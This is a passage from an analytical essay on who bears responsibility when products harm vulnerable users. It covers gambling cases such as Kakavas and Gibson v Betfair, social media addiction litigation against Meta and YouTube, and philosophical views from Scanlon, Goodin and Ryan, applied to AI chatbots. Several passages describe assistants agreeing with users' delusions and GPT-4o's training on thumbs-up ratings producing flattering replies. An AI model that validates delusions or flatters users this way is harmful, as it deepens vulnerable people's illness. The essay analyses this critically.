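Losing health sooner also differs from losing money sooner. Briggs found that William Hill had hastened Calvert's financial ruin without adding to the total harm in any definable way. But a user who becomes psychotic a year earlier than he otherwise would have loses a year of good health, which a California court could treat as additional injury.

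### Kakavas, who could have stayed away

Crown Casino in Melbourne had reason to know Harry Kakavas's history. Mental health professionals diagnosed him with pathological gambling in 1996. In 1998 he went to prison for a $286,000 fraud, which he said he had committed partly to fund his gambling. He had once asked Crown to keep him out. Crown banned him in 1998 over robbery charges that a court later dismissed, and he spent the next six years asking to return.

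Robinson writes in *The Conscience of the King* that Crown considered lifting the ban only after its managers learned he was losing millions of dollars in Las Vegas. Crown obtained a psychologist's report that he no longer had a gambling problem. It then offered him a private jet, higher stakes and a 20 per cent rebate on his losses, and took him to the Australian Open tennis. The trial judge called its process for readmitting him "uncoordinated, unstructured and unsatisfactory".

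Between June 2005 and August 2006, Kakavas staked $1.479 billion at baccarat on 30 visits and lost $20.5 million. A police order also banned him from a casino in Sydney. By then, Victorian law extended such orders to Melbourne and required him to forfeit any winnings to the state, though he could still lose his own money at Crown.

A judge struck out Kakavas's negligence claim against Crown Melbourne before trial. That left unconscionable conduct, a doctrine under which a court can undo a transaction if one side exploited the other's special disadvantage. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013), all seven judges of the High Court of Australia ruled against him. They did not accept that his urge to gamble was a special disadvantage that made him susceptible to exploitation, because he could make rational decisions in his own interests and sometimes chose not to gamble. They also held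 that Crown had not knowingly victimised him.

The second part of the ruling may matter more to other companies. Paterson and Ryan explain in *Casino Not Liable for Bets Made by Problem Gambler* that Kakavas had to prove that Crown actually knew of his disadvantage or deliberately ignored it. Showing that reasonable enquiries would have revealed it was not enough. The court required "proof of a predatory state of mind", and indifference to a customer's interests does not meet that standard.

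Robinson objects that the judges misunderstood addiction. Kakavas ran a profitable property business, but a person can manage most of life well and be helpless in one setting. In an earlier Australian case, the court protected a solicitor who had given large gifts to a woman he was infatuated with, and nobody suggested that he couldn't run his practice. Robinson also thinks it odd to treat a gambling addict's skilful bargaining for readmission to a casino as a sign of good judgment. Her objection also applies to delusions, since someone can hold down a job while becoming convinced, over months of late-night conversation, that a chatbot has chosen him for a mission.

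An AI company could cite *Kakavas* against an adult who appeared competent and could have closed the app, but the case would be much less useful against the parents of a teenager. The judges gave examples of customers whom a casino might exploit, including a widowed pensioner invited to gamble her pension cheque and anyone who is "intoxicated, adolescent or even incompetent". The case also concerned Crown's state of mind, which is not an issue in a claim for a defective product.

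English judges recently took a similar view of consent. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), a recovering gambling addict complained that Sky Betting and Gaming had used his data to send him targeted marketing. The trial judge found that his addiction left his consent "insufficiently freely given". The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in April, holding that the test for consent is objective and that his vulnerability was irrelevant, and sent the case back to the High Court. By that reasoning, a chatbot user's agreement to the processing of personal data could be valid even if the user was unwell, but that would not mean the user had agreed to be harmed. IMGL's *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers* notes that the ruling also contains warnings about treating vulnerable people's data fairly.

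### Regulators require companies to act

Regulators placed more responsibility on companies even as gamblers were losing in court. The Gambling Commission now requires online operators in Britain to monitor customers for signs of harm, such as heavy spending or long sessions, and to act on what they find. Since 2025, adults may stake at most £5 per spin on online slots, or £2 if they are under 25. Operators also pay a compulsory levy for research, prevention and treatment. Because the levy replaced voluntary donations, it partly answers the complaint that the industry chose which research to fund.

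Forrest and McHale report that British operators incurred £188 million in penalties between 2017 and March 2023, typically for failing to assess customers who were losing large amounts. The biggest operators then began to turn away riskier business, and their gross revenue fell by about 16 per cent even though they had more active accounts. The fall suggests that companies could identify many of the riskier customers when they had to, and that they had been earning a lot from them.

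Under Britain's Gambling Act 2005, breaking the Commission's code does not by itself make an operator liable to a civil claim, so a company can pay a large fine without owing compensation to the person who lost the money.

In April 2025 the city of Baltimore sued the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel under its consumer protection law. The city alleges that the companies used customers' data to identify people with gambling problems and target them with bonuses. Like the states' deception claims against OpenAI, the suit does not depend on any one person's history.

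### What account data and chat logs reveal

Lee Gibson lost more than £1.4 million on Betfair's betting exchange between 2009 and 2019. He sued for negligence, claiming the company knew or should have known he was a problem gambler. He placed more than five bets a day on average, lost over £30,000 on some days, and had a personal manager who received regular reports on his betting.

Lee Gibson lost his case against Betfair in the Court of Appeal (*Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)*, 2025). Betfair had repeatedly asked where his money came from, mainly to guard against money laundering, and he had shown that he owned many rental properties. In 2018 his manager at Betfair asked whether he was comfortable with his spending, and he said he was. The judges accepted that he had hidden his problem and misled the company, and that at the time it would have been very difficult to spot a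 problem gambler from betting data alone. They left open whether companies can do so today.

The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) told gambling operators that they owe customers no general duty of care. The trial judge in Gibson's claim against Betfair had held that the company owed him no relevant duty, but the Court of Appeal expressly declined to decide the point because his claim failed on other grounds. A gambler with better evidence of what the company knew could raise the question again.

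An AI company can recognise a customer in trouble more easily than Betfair can. Betting records show stakes and times, and somebody has to infer from them what is going on in the customer's life, whereas chatbot users often describe it themselves. A user might tell an assistant that he hasn't slept for a week and that number plates are sending him messages. Those are symptoms a doctor would want to know about, and the assistant has to process his words to reply.

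Some users conceal their intentions, as Gibson did. Asking users whether they are all right may not help, since Gibson gave a false reassurance and a person in a delusion may believe that nothing is wrong. If a company searched millions of private conversations for signs of illness, it would miss some ill users and flag some healthy ones, and many users would object to the search.

Courts would have to decide whether a company knows something that only its software has processed. Under *Kakavas*, a company could argue that no employee read the conversation, so nobody knew of the user's condition or set out to exploit it. The test in Gibson's case was broader and also covered what Betfair ought to have known. A company that can estimate how many of its users show signs of psychosis has some means of recognising those signs, though an estimate based on a sample does not identify every affected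 user. If its software flagged a user's conversation and the assistant kept agreeing with him, the company would find it difficult to argue, as Betfair did, that it had no way to recognise the problem.

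## How social media companies pointed to other troubles in users' lives

A depressed teenager may also be living with abuse, bullying or poverty, or have a family history of depression. Social media companies have used such facts to argue that something else in the user's life caused the harm. In 2026 a jury in Los Angeles and a judge in New Mexico rejected that argument, and Meta is contesting both decisions.

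### The case of K.G.M.

K.G.M. is a 20-year-old woman from Chico, California, whose lawyers called her Kaley in court. She sued Meta (which owns Instagram and Facebook), YouTube, TikTok and Snap (which makes Snapchat). TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Her case was a bellwether, one of many similar cases that is tried early to show how juries respond to the evidence. About 2,000 related suits by parents and school districts were pending.

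She started using YouTube at 6. She joined Instagram, which has a minimum age of 13, at 9 according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial* (2026), or at 11 according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). She testified that she was on social media "all day long" as a child, ran to the school bathroom to check the likes on her posts, and withdrew from her friends and family. She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people fixate on flaws in their appearance that others barely notice.

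Her lawyers blamed the design of the apps, including endless feeds, autoplaying videos, notifications, and filters that alter faces. They avoided blaming the posts because of Section 230. Judge Carolyn Kuhl repeatedly told jurors not to consider the content K.G.M. had seen. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes part of her instruction. The companies could be liable only for harm caused by how they designed or ran their platforms. If a girl spent five hours looking at pictures of thin models, jurors could blame Instagram for the endless feed but not for the pictures.

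The jury also saw internal Meta documents. In one, about winning over teenagers, the company wrote that "we must bring them in as tweens". According to Michigan Public, another showed that Instagram was four times as likely as rival apps to keep 11-year-old users. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked on the witness stand why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience, but K.G.M. said she couldn't stop.

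Meta argued that her mental health problems had nothing to do with Instagram. Her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and Meta stressed that "not one of her therapists identified social media as the cause". This was serious evidence, because childhood abuse raises the risk of mental illness and her therapists had written their notes to treat her, not to help either side in a lawsuit.

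YouTube relied less on K.G.M.'s medical history, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case* (2026). The company argued that its video service is more like television than social media, and that she had used it less as she grew older. By its data, she had averaged about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos, since the feature began. That figure is a good answer to a complaint about endless scrolling, but it leaves out the years in which she said her compulsive use began, because YouTube launched Shorts in 2020, when she was about 14. It also doesn't cover the automatic playing of ordinary videos.

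### Why proof of other causes did not defeat the claim

On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found both companies liable. Two of the twelve jurors consistently dissented, but California requires only nine to agree. The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta ($4.2 million) and 30 per cent to YouTube ($1.8 million).

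The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta required jurors to decide whether the company was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and whether that negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." Instagram did not have to be the only cause of her illness, or even the main one. K.G.M. had the burden of proof, so Meta could win on causation by leaving jurors unconvinced that Instagram had made her any worse. But evidence of abuse at home doesn't by itself rule out that the app contributed. An unhappy child may spend more time on her phone to get away from her family, and the phone may then make her worse.

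The therapists' notes were also weaker evidence than they seem, because a therapist who never asked about Instagram would have had nothing to record about it. Still, a note written at the time that linked her symptoms to the app would have been more convincing than her later account of what made her ill.

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had tried to win on the same argument before the trial, when it was still a defendant. It pointed out that K.G.M. already had mental health problems when she started using TikTok. Kuhl replied in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) that a jury would have to decide whether TikTok had then "contributed to or increased such harms". Snap cited the many other documented causes of her injuries and got a similar answer.

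The companies also argued that a warning in the terms of service would have changed nothing, because neither K.G.M. nor her mother had read them. Kuhl was not persuaded, because K.G.M.'s expert had argued that a useful warning would be large and prominent. K.G.M.'s mother testified that she learned about the dangers from a television programme, long after her daughter had started using the apps, and that she would never have given her a phone if she had known. The jury found that both companies had failed to warn users adequately and that this failure, too, was a substantial factor in the harm.

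Jurors could not assign any percentage of the blame to K.G.M., her family, TikTok or Snap. The *Verdict Form* on damages has lines only for Meta and YouTube, and the two figures had to add up to 100 per cent. A company has to raise and prove comparative fault as a defence, so the missing lines don't mean that California law rules it out in such cases.

The jurors gave yes-or-no answers without reasons. They may have doubted Meta's account of her home life, or accepted all of it and concluded that Instagram had made a bad situation worse. They also had to give a single damages figure, which doesn't show how they separated the harm the apps did from the harm she would have suffered anyway.

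### Appeals and later trials

Meta asked Kuhl to throw out the verdict, arguing that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Varona, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). The argument has some merit, because nobody would become addicted to a feed without content. Kuhl refused on 9 June, finding substantial evidence that K.G.M. was "harmed by the design features of Instagram", whatever the content (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). She also upheld the punitive damages, citing evidence of a "willful and conscious disregard" for young users' safety, as quoted by the plaintiff's lawyers (Social Media Victims Law Center, *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict*, 2026).

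Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said that YouTube would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The appeal lets the companies challenge the rulings that allowed the case to reach a jury. Eric Goldman, a law professor who supports Section 230, said the trials could "get entirely vaporized", according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates*.

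Few other plaintiffs have reached a verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trial in Los Angeles settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen settled with all the companies. A second trial, with two plaintiffs aged 16 and 18, began in late October. Meta settled with one days before it began and with the other during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant. Because of these settlements, it is still unclear how other juries would weigh a plaintiff's home life against an app's design.

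### New Mexico and Tennessee

In the first of two stages in New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury had to decide whether the company had misled people about the safety of its platforms. The jury counted users under 18 who would not have joined if they had been properly informed of the risks, regardless of any other troubles in their lives. On 24 March it found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

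Users' other troubles mattered more in the second stage, when a judge without a jury considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right held by the general public. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August, accepted that abuse, violence and poor neighbourhoods also threaten young people's mental health in the state. It still held Meta liable, because under New Mexico law a cause "need not be the only explanation" for a harm.

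The judge compared New Mexico's teenagers to a plaintiff with an eggshell skull, meaning that even if they are more fragile than teenagers elsewhere, Meta is still responsible for what it did to them. He had already found, on the evidence of doctors, teachers and statisticians, that Meta had harmed them. He used the comparison only to explain why other causes didn't excuse Meta.

Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions and clean up but not to close. The judge adopted the comparison and treated psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. He had cut the state's proposed 15-year plan to five years and lowered the amount further because other social media companies shared responsibility, but he still held Meta liable.

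PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* adds that the judge limited minors to 90 hours a month and required warnings. Meta plans to appeal. The judge declined to ban infinite scroll or autoplay because he thought banning them at only one company would hurt its ability to compete. He also thought a ban might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment, since those features affect how content appears. Kuhl, by contrast, had allowed jurors to hold Meta liable for the same kind of feature. Another New Mexico ruling, in October, imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta over privacy and hate speech, not these claims.

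Tennessee accused Meta before a jury of concealing harm to young people's mental health. Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told* reports that a Meta safety executive could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but believed the evidence showed only "problematic use". An executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm testified that protecting children also protects profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. Hall (2026) reports in *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media lawsuit* that Tennessee then settled.

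### The August 2026 settlement

On 18 August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in a federal court in Oakland. Eight days later, Meta announced a settlement worth up to $17.1 billion with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Meta (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion over ten years, but about $5.3 billion of that depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments.

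Meta admitted no wrongdoing. When the parties announced the agreement, it still needed a judge's approval. For users under 18, its main design terms are:

- a daily limit of two hours across Instagram and Facebook combined, which only a parent can lift
- a block on using the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., also subject to a parent's control
- no notifications by default overnight or during school hours
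- pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use, and when the day's total reaches 60 and 90 minutes
- hidden counts of likes and reactions by default
- no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option to turn off automatic play and the personalised feed
- private accounts by default, and tighter limits on contact from unknown adults.

Meta must also improve its age checks and give an independent auditor access to its data and staff. Direct messages are exempt from the time limits so teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family. If YouTube and TikTok accept similar rules, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block increases to nine hours.

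Critics object that the settlement does not restrict infinite scroll. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), argues that it relies too heavily on parents to police their children. But most of the limits apply to every teenager by default, so they take effect without anyone having to decide what caused a particular child's illness. Individuals and schools can still sue, and under its terms the settlement does not set a legal standard of care outside the participating states and territories.

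### The best case for the companies

Meta says publicly that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Three of its experts in the New Mexico case testified that studies do not definitively show that social media causes mental illness. A report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, lists gun violence, poverty, isolation and climate change among the proposed explanations for the recent decline in teenagers' mental health. Even Kuhl, who let K.G.M.'s experts testify, found that many of the studies they relied on were based on correlations, according to *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025). Such correlations could also arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

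The average differences are also modest. In a 2023 survey, New Mexico high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36 per cent more likely than other students to have symptoms of depression and 17 per cent more likely to have symptoms of anxiety. The link between smoking and lung cancer is far stronger. Even if social media caused the whole difference in depression, cutting back to the other students' level would spare only about a quarter of the heavy users who have symptoms of depression (0.36 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 0.26).

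Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, adjusted for other factors recorded in the survey and drew on medical research. He estimated that 21 per cent of New Mexico's 11-to-17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. A company can argue that, by the same estimate, 79 per cent would have had the concern anyway. A depressed teenager who uses Instagram therefore can't win a case on the statistics alone and needs evidence about her own life, as K.G.M. had. But Ward's estimate leaves out teenagers who would have been ill anyway but became worse, which is the kind of harm K.G.M. alleged.

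The states also have evidence that goes beyond correlation. Jean Twenge, another expert for New Mexico, testified that most studies following teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression. She added that people in experiments who gave up social media or cut back became less lonely and less depressed. Experiments help rule out the possibility that unhappiness merely drives people online, though participants know they are using social media less and may expect to feel better.

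The judge preferred the state's experts because they had considered a wider range of evidence. He also noted that three of Meta's experts don't regularly treat patients, though that is weak evidence of how well they evaluate a study.

A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. If 100 girls use an app, and five drop 20 points on a 100-point scale of wellbeing while the other 95 feel no different, the average falls by only one point. That average can't show whether the app harmed a particular girl.

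The K.G.M. verdict has limits too. One jury, with two members dissenting, ruled on one woman's evidence, and its answers do not bind other juries. The trial also left out people who benefit from social media. The New Mexico judge found that social media helps members of marginalised groups find support they may lack offline. Goldman warns in Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* that redesigned platforms may help some victims while harming communities that had no voice in the case. A jury can decide whether a company should compensate K.G.M. without hearing from the people a redesign would affect.

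### A feed and an assistant

A social media feed ranks other people's posts, whereas an AI assistant writes its own replies. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* argues that an AI company probably can't present itself as a neutral host, because the output comes from its own algorithm and training data. If courts agree, families suing over chatbots won't need jurors to ignore the content, and could show them a reply that told a man his delusion was true.

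But a company that loses legal protection as a host may gain it as a speaker. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that if content belongs to the platform itself, the First Amendment should in theory cover it. The firm adds that a ruling of 5 August 2026 casts doubt on this trade-off. In it, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts addictive feeds and timed notifications for minors.

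Kuhl's reasoning transfers best to assistant features that work the same way whatever the subject, such as notifications or a question at the end of every reply to keep the user talking. It fits validation less well, because "You're right" is harmless when the user is asking about a recipe and dangerous when he believes that strangers are stealing his thoughts. A family therefore can't separate the harm from the words, but its lawyers can focus on training instead. Rewarding GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings was a design choice by OpenAI, even though the result was speech, and it favoured replies that users liked on any subject.

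Meta's argument about K.G.M.'s home life would also be riskier for an AI company to make. Instagram can show a girl an endless feed without anyone mentioning abuse at home, but people often tell an assistant about such things directly. Suppose a user describes a violent father or a recent death, the assistant then encourages him to trust nobody else, and he has a breakdown. The company can still call the father or the death a cause, but the user's messages about it were also a reason for the assistant to respond with more care.

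The New Mexico judge briefly addressed chatbots, because Meta offers them too. He said Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. He found it "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that users would misuse chatbots in ways that harm themselves or others. Families could cite this finding against OpenAI's defense that Adam Raine's use was unforeseeable. However, the ruling does not bind California courts, and the judge's order covers romantic and sexualised conversations, not delusions or suicide.

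The social media cases help adults less. The Los Angeles jury in K.G.M. considered the danger of Instagram "when used by a minor", and the settlement's design terms protect people under 18. Allan Brooks was in his late forties when, by his account, ChatGPT drew him into delusions. A court could accept everything the jury found about children and still expect more caution from Brooks.

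## How responsibility should be shared between user and designer

Suppose a woman who doesn't know she has photosensitive epilepsy plays a new video game. One scene flashes fifteen times a second, and she has a seizure. Her epilepsy is one cause of the seizure, because a player without it would not have been harmed. But she is not at all to blame, since she couldn't have known the scene was dangerous for her. The studio still had a duty to slow the flashing, because game developers know that some players have this condition and the change would have cost almost nothing.

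Blame depends on what someone knew and could control at the time, but a duty to prevent harm depends on what they can do about it and how great a burden that would be. A lifeguard has a duty to rescue a swimmer even if she did nothing to cause the trouble. If the studio had made its game before anyone knew about photosensitive epilepsy, it would not have deserved blame for causing the seizure, but it would have had to change the scene once it learned of the danger.

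People who blame the user often assume that because the user helped cause the harm, the user had a duty to prevent it. The illness of the man with the number plates may have made a difference to what happened, but so may the model's replies, as the hypothetical harm rates for vulnerable users illustrated. He is also no more at fault for his illness than the woman is for her epilepsy. To clear the company, its lawyers need another argument, usually that he chose to keep talking to the model.

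### When a choice shifts responsibility

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) when a choice can have that effect. He set out an earlier version of the theory in his lectures *The Significance of Choice*.

Scanlon describes the reasons people have for wanting outcomes to depend on their choices. Someone who orders her own dinner will probably get food she likes. A present means more if the giver picked it. An adult who isn't allowed to make a choice that other adults make is marked as incompetent. These reasons weaken when the conditions for choosing are bad. A diner who can't read the menu, for example, may eat better if a friend orders. For Scanlon, a choice shifts responsibility only if those conditions were good enough, which depends on what other people did to provide them.

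Scanlon's main example concerns town officials who must move hazardous waste before it seeps into the water supply. Digging it up will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of sensitive people nearby. The officials fence the sites, put up signs, wet the waste, cover the trucks, work when few people are about and warn residents to stay indoors. Two people still get hurt. Voorhoeve, in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, calls them Walker, who never hears the warnings and goes for his usual stroll, and Curious, who hears them and goes to the site to watch.

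Scanlon thinks Curious has no right to complain because the officials gave her a real chance to avoid the danger and protected her in other ways too. Many people would instead say she gave up that right when she ignored the warnings. Scanlon calls this the Forfeiture View, and the legal defence of assumption of risk rests on a similar idea. A third resident hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks pass. He never decided to take a risk, yet Scanlon thinks he has no more right to complain than Curious.

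For Scanlon, the important thing is that people had a choice under good conditions, whether or not they consciously made one. By the same reasoning, the officials would not have done enough for Curious if they had left the trucks uncovered to save a little money and relied on a sign, even though she went to the site voluntarily.

### Whether a warning beneath a chat box is enough

A typical notice beneath a chat box tells users that the assistant can make mistakes and that they should check important information. That may be enough for a student who asks for the date of a battle, because she has been warned that the answer could be wrong and can look up the date in a minute.

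The notice helps the man with the number plates much less, because it doesn't mention delusions and appears under every reply, including the accurate ones. The assistant also undercuts it by telling him he has spotted something most people would miss, much as a guard at the fence would undercut the warning by assuring Curious that the chemicals couldn't hurt someone as healthy as her.

The officials first wetted the waste and covered the trucks, then used warnings for the danger that remained. If a company could have made its model less validating at a reasonable cost but relied on a notice instead, it failed to reduce the danger before warning people about it.

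Agreeing to terms of use doesn't fix this. Scanlon (2013), in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, imagines someone who clicks "Agree" to install an update and wonders whether the small print gave Bill Gates half their income. Scanlon thinks an agreement can bind people who didn't read it carefully, but generally only to what they should reasonably have understood. When the stakes are very high, others may have to make sure the person really consents. Few ChatGPT users would understand from OpenAI's terms that they were accepting a risk of psychosis.

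A company can fairly reply that Scanlon doesn't demand perfect protection. In another of his examples, a gym that is closing may give away shoes left in its lockers after notifying its members, even if one of them forgets. But that member loses only a pair of shoes.

The main objection to Scanlon is that the warning did Curious no good, because it was what made her want to see the site. Voorhoeve brings this out by giving the officials a choice of three policies:

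| Policy | What happens to Walker | What happens to Curious |
|---|---|---|
| Warn everyone in standard terms | Stays healthy | Severe, permanent lung damage |
| Warn fewer people, but more vividly | Severe, permanent lung damage | Stays healthy |
| Cut emissions, but warn fewer people | A cough for a week | Stays healthy |

Voorhoeve prefers the first policy to the second because a warned person can at least avoid the harm. He prefers the third to both, although under the Forfeiture View Walker's cough would count for more than Curious's ruined lungs. In his view, people have a claim to conditions in which they are likely to choose well. A less validating assistant resembles the third policy if it slightly annoys many users but spares a few a breakdown.

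Scanlon answers that people in general have reason to value a warning, and that officials can't tailor their policies to each resident. But officials can often predict that some residents will ignore a warning, even when they don't know which ones. Stemplowska, in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, compares such a warning to a vaccine that doctors know will not work for a particular 5 per cent of the population. Injecting those people does nothing to protect them. OpenAI estimates how many of its users show signs of psychosis each week, so it can predict that some of them will be unable to use a warning. Unlike a sign on a fence, an assistant can also respond differently to each user.

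### Duties that come from dependence

The political philosopher Robert Goodin would start with the user's vulnerability rather than the user's choice. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he argues that special duties come from vulnerability, not from promises and contracts as people often assume, and so extend to people to whom we have promised nothing. According to the blog post *The Vulnerability Principle*, he holds that we have special responsibilities to protect others to the extent that they depend on our choices or are especially vulnerable to them. This principle explains why parents owe so much to a baby who never agreed to anything.

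On this view, terms of use can't determine what a company owes. When a frightened man is alone with an assistant late at night, its reply depends heavily on how the developer trained it. The principle also covers people who never used the product, such as Suzanne Adams, if ChatGPT did reinforce her son's delusions.

Critics object that vulnerability can't be the only source of special duties. The blog post *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* accepts that some of these duties arise without consent, but argues that many also rest on voluntary acts or on what people have done for each other. A doctor owes more to a patient she has agreed to treat than to an equally sick stranger. OpenAI could say that it offered a general assistant and never agreed to be anyone's therapist, but its deliberate choice to train ChatGPT to keep talking with suicidal users weakens that reply. Because it took on those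 conversations, it owes those users some care even on the critics' view.

Goodin's principle is also more useful for identifying who has a duty than for determining how much they must do. For example, a bartender's customers depend on him in some ways, but he doesn't have to follow them home.

### Correcting the person or changing the product

In *Blaming the Victim* (1971), the American psychologist William Ryan described how well-meaning people can end up defending an unjust arrangement. They notice a social problem, study how the people who suffer from it differ from everyone else, treat that difference as the cause, and design a programme to correct it. One of Ryan's examples was a campaign that urged mothers to stop their children eating flakes of lead paint. He agreed that mothers needed the information, but a campaign that only informed mothers suited the landlords who had left the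 paint on the walls.

Researchers who list the illnesses and habits of people harmed by chatbots can follow Ryan's pattern too, particularly if they end by recommending lessons in how to use AI. But an explanation can fit that pattern and still be true. Some people would have become psychotic without a chatbot, and a doctor who refused to ask about sleep or drugs, for fear of blaming the victim, would give them poor care. Ryan's analysis is a reason to examine the product as well as the person, but it can't show which of them caused the harm.

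Chater and Loewenstein (2023) make a similar argument about public policy in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, and they criticise their own past work too. Both are behavioural scientists who spent years on nudges, small changes that help individuals choose better without changing the rules. They now think this focus on individuals, which they call the i-frame, draws attention away from the system of laws and institutions, which they call the s-frame. Corporations that oppose regulation have encouraged the i-frame. In *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, an extract from their later book, they describe an American advertisement in which an actor in Native American costume paddles through floating rubbish. The advertisement blamed litter on the people who drop it and did not mention the companies that sell throwaway packaging.

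They cite 126 trials covering 23 million people, in which nudges had an average effect of 1.4 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent in trials published in academic journals. Nudges may also weaken support for stronger measures. In one set of experiments, people who heard about a nudge towards green energy became less supportive of a carbon tax, though their support rose again when they learned how little the nudge would achieve. A break reminder could similarly make a regulator less inclined to ask why the assistant agrees with delusions.

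Behavioural scientists who work in government object that they use nudges alongside laws, and that the individual and systemic frames are hard to separate. A default setting, for instance, can work on individuals and still change what a whole population does. The evidence that individual measures reduce support for systemic ones is also mixed. Chater and Loewenstein cite a review that found only a small effect on policy support, and later research in Australia and Iran found none. A company that offers break reminders may therefore also be willing to retrain its model.

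### The protests over GPT-4o

Many users don't want this protection. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, but restored it for paying users within days after they protested. It retired the model on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users were planning demonstrations outside the company's San Francisco headquarters.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote that GPT-4o had "saved me from anxiety and depression". Another compared OpenAI's decision to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, more than half also appealed to users' rights, compared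 with about 15 per cent of the others.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studied 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29 per cent mentioned users' rights, and 28 per cent mentioned the lack of an equal replacement. Some posts gave two reasons. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, and people who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use the protesters' hashtag. Even so, its supporters gave reasons other than enjoying flattery.

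OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o partly by noting that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The figure understates demand if it counts free users, who could not choose the model. It also doesn't measure how much the remaining users would lose.

Their complaint about paternalism is serious, and Scanlon's theory helps to assess it. He thinks a law that restricts people for their own good is likely to seem justified when four conditions hold. The wrong choice would harm them badly, the circumstances make it hard to choose well, the choice expresses little that matters to them, and the temptation is so common that the law doesn't single out one group as inferior. In Scanlon's view, a seat belt law easily meets these conditions. Withdrawing GPT-4o from every adult is harder to justify, because many users cared deeply about whom they talked to and most were not in danger.

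The case for changing how a model answers a delusion is better. If an assistant disagrees with the man with the number plates, he can still believe whatever he likes, so the company hasn't made any decision for him. OpenAI went further in September 2025, when it confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model from the one the user had picked. That might help someone in crisis, but a grieving widow who was in no danger could reasonably resent it.

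She might also feel that OpenAI was treating her grief as a symptom. The #keep4o community has called the label "unhealthy attachment" a "harmful stigmatization". In October 2026 one supporter still insisted that the campaign was neither delusion nor illness, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the protests. People with a mental illness have more to lose. Many manage it well, and if a diagnosis meant fewer choices, some would hide it from the assistant and perhaps from their doctors. But companies also stigmatize illness when they cite a customer's illness as the reason they owe him nothing.

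Making an assistant safer for some users can take a supportive tool away from others. *Risks and impositions*, a philosophy forum discussion, quotes Scanlon's view that people who benefit from a risky project can object to safety rules that are too strict. He compares objections one person at a time, so the mild irritation of a million users cannot together outweigh one user's psychosis. Someone who loses the only support that kept her out of hospital has a much stronger objection, and a designer can't dismiss it just because she belongs to a majority.

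### When the design creates the attachment

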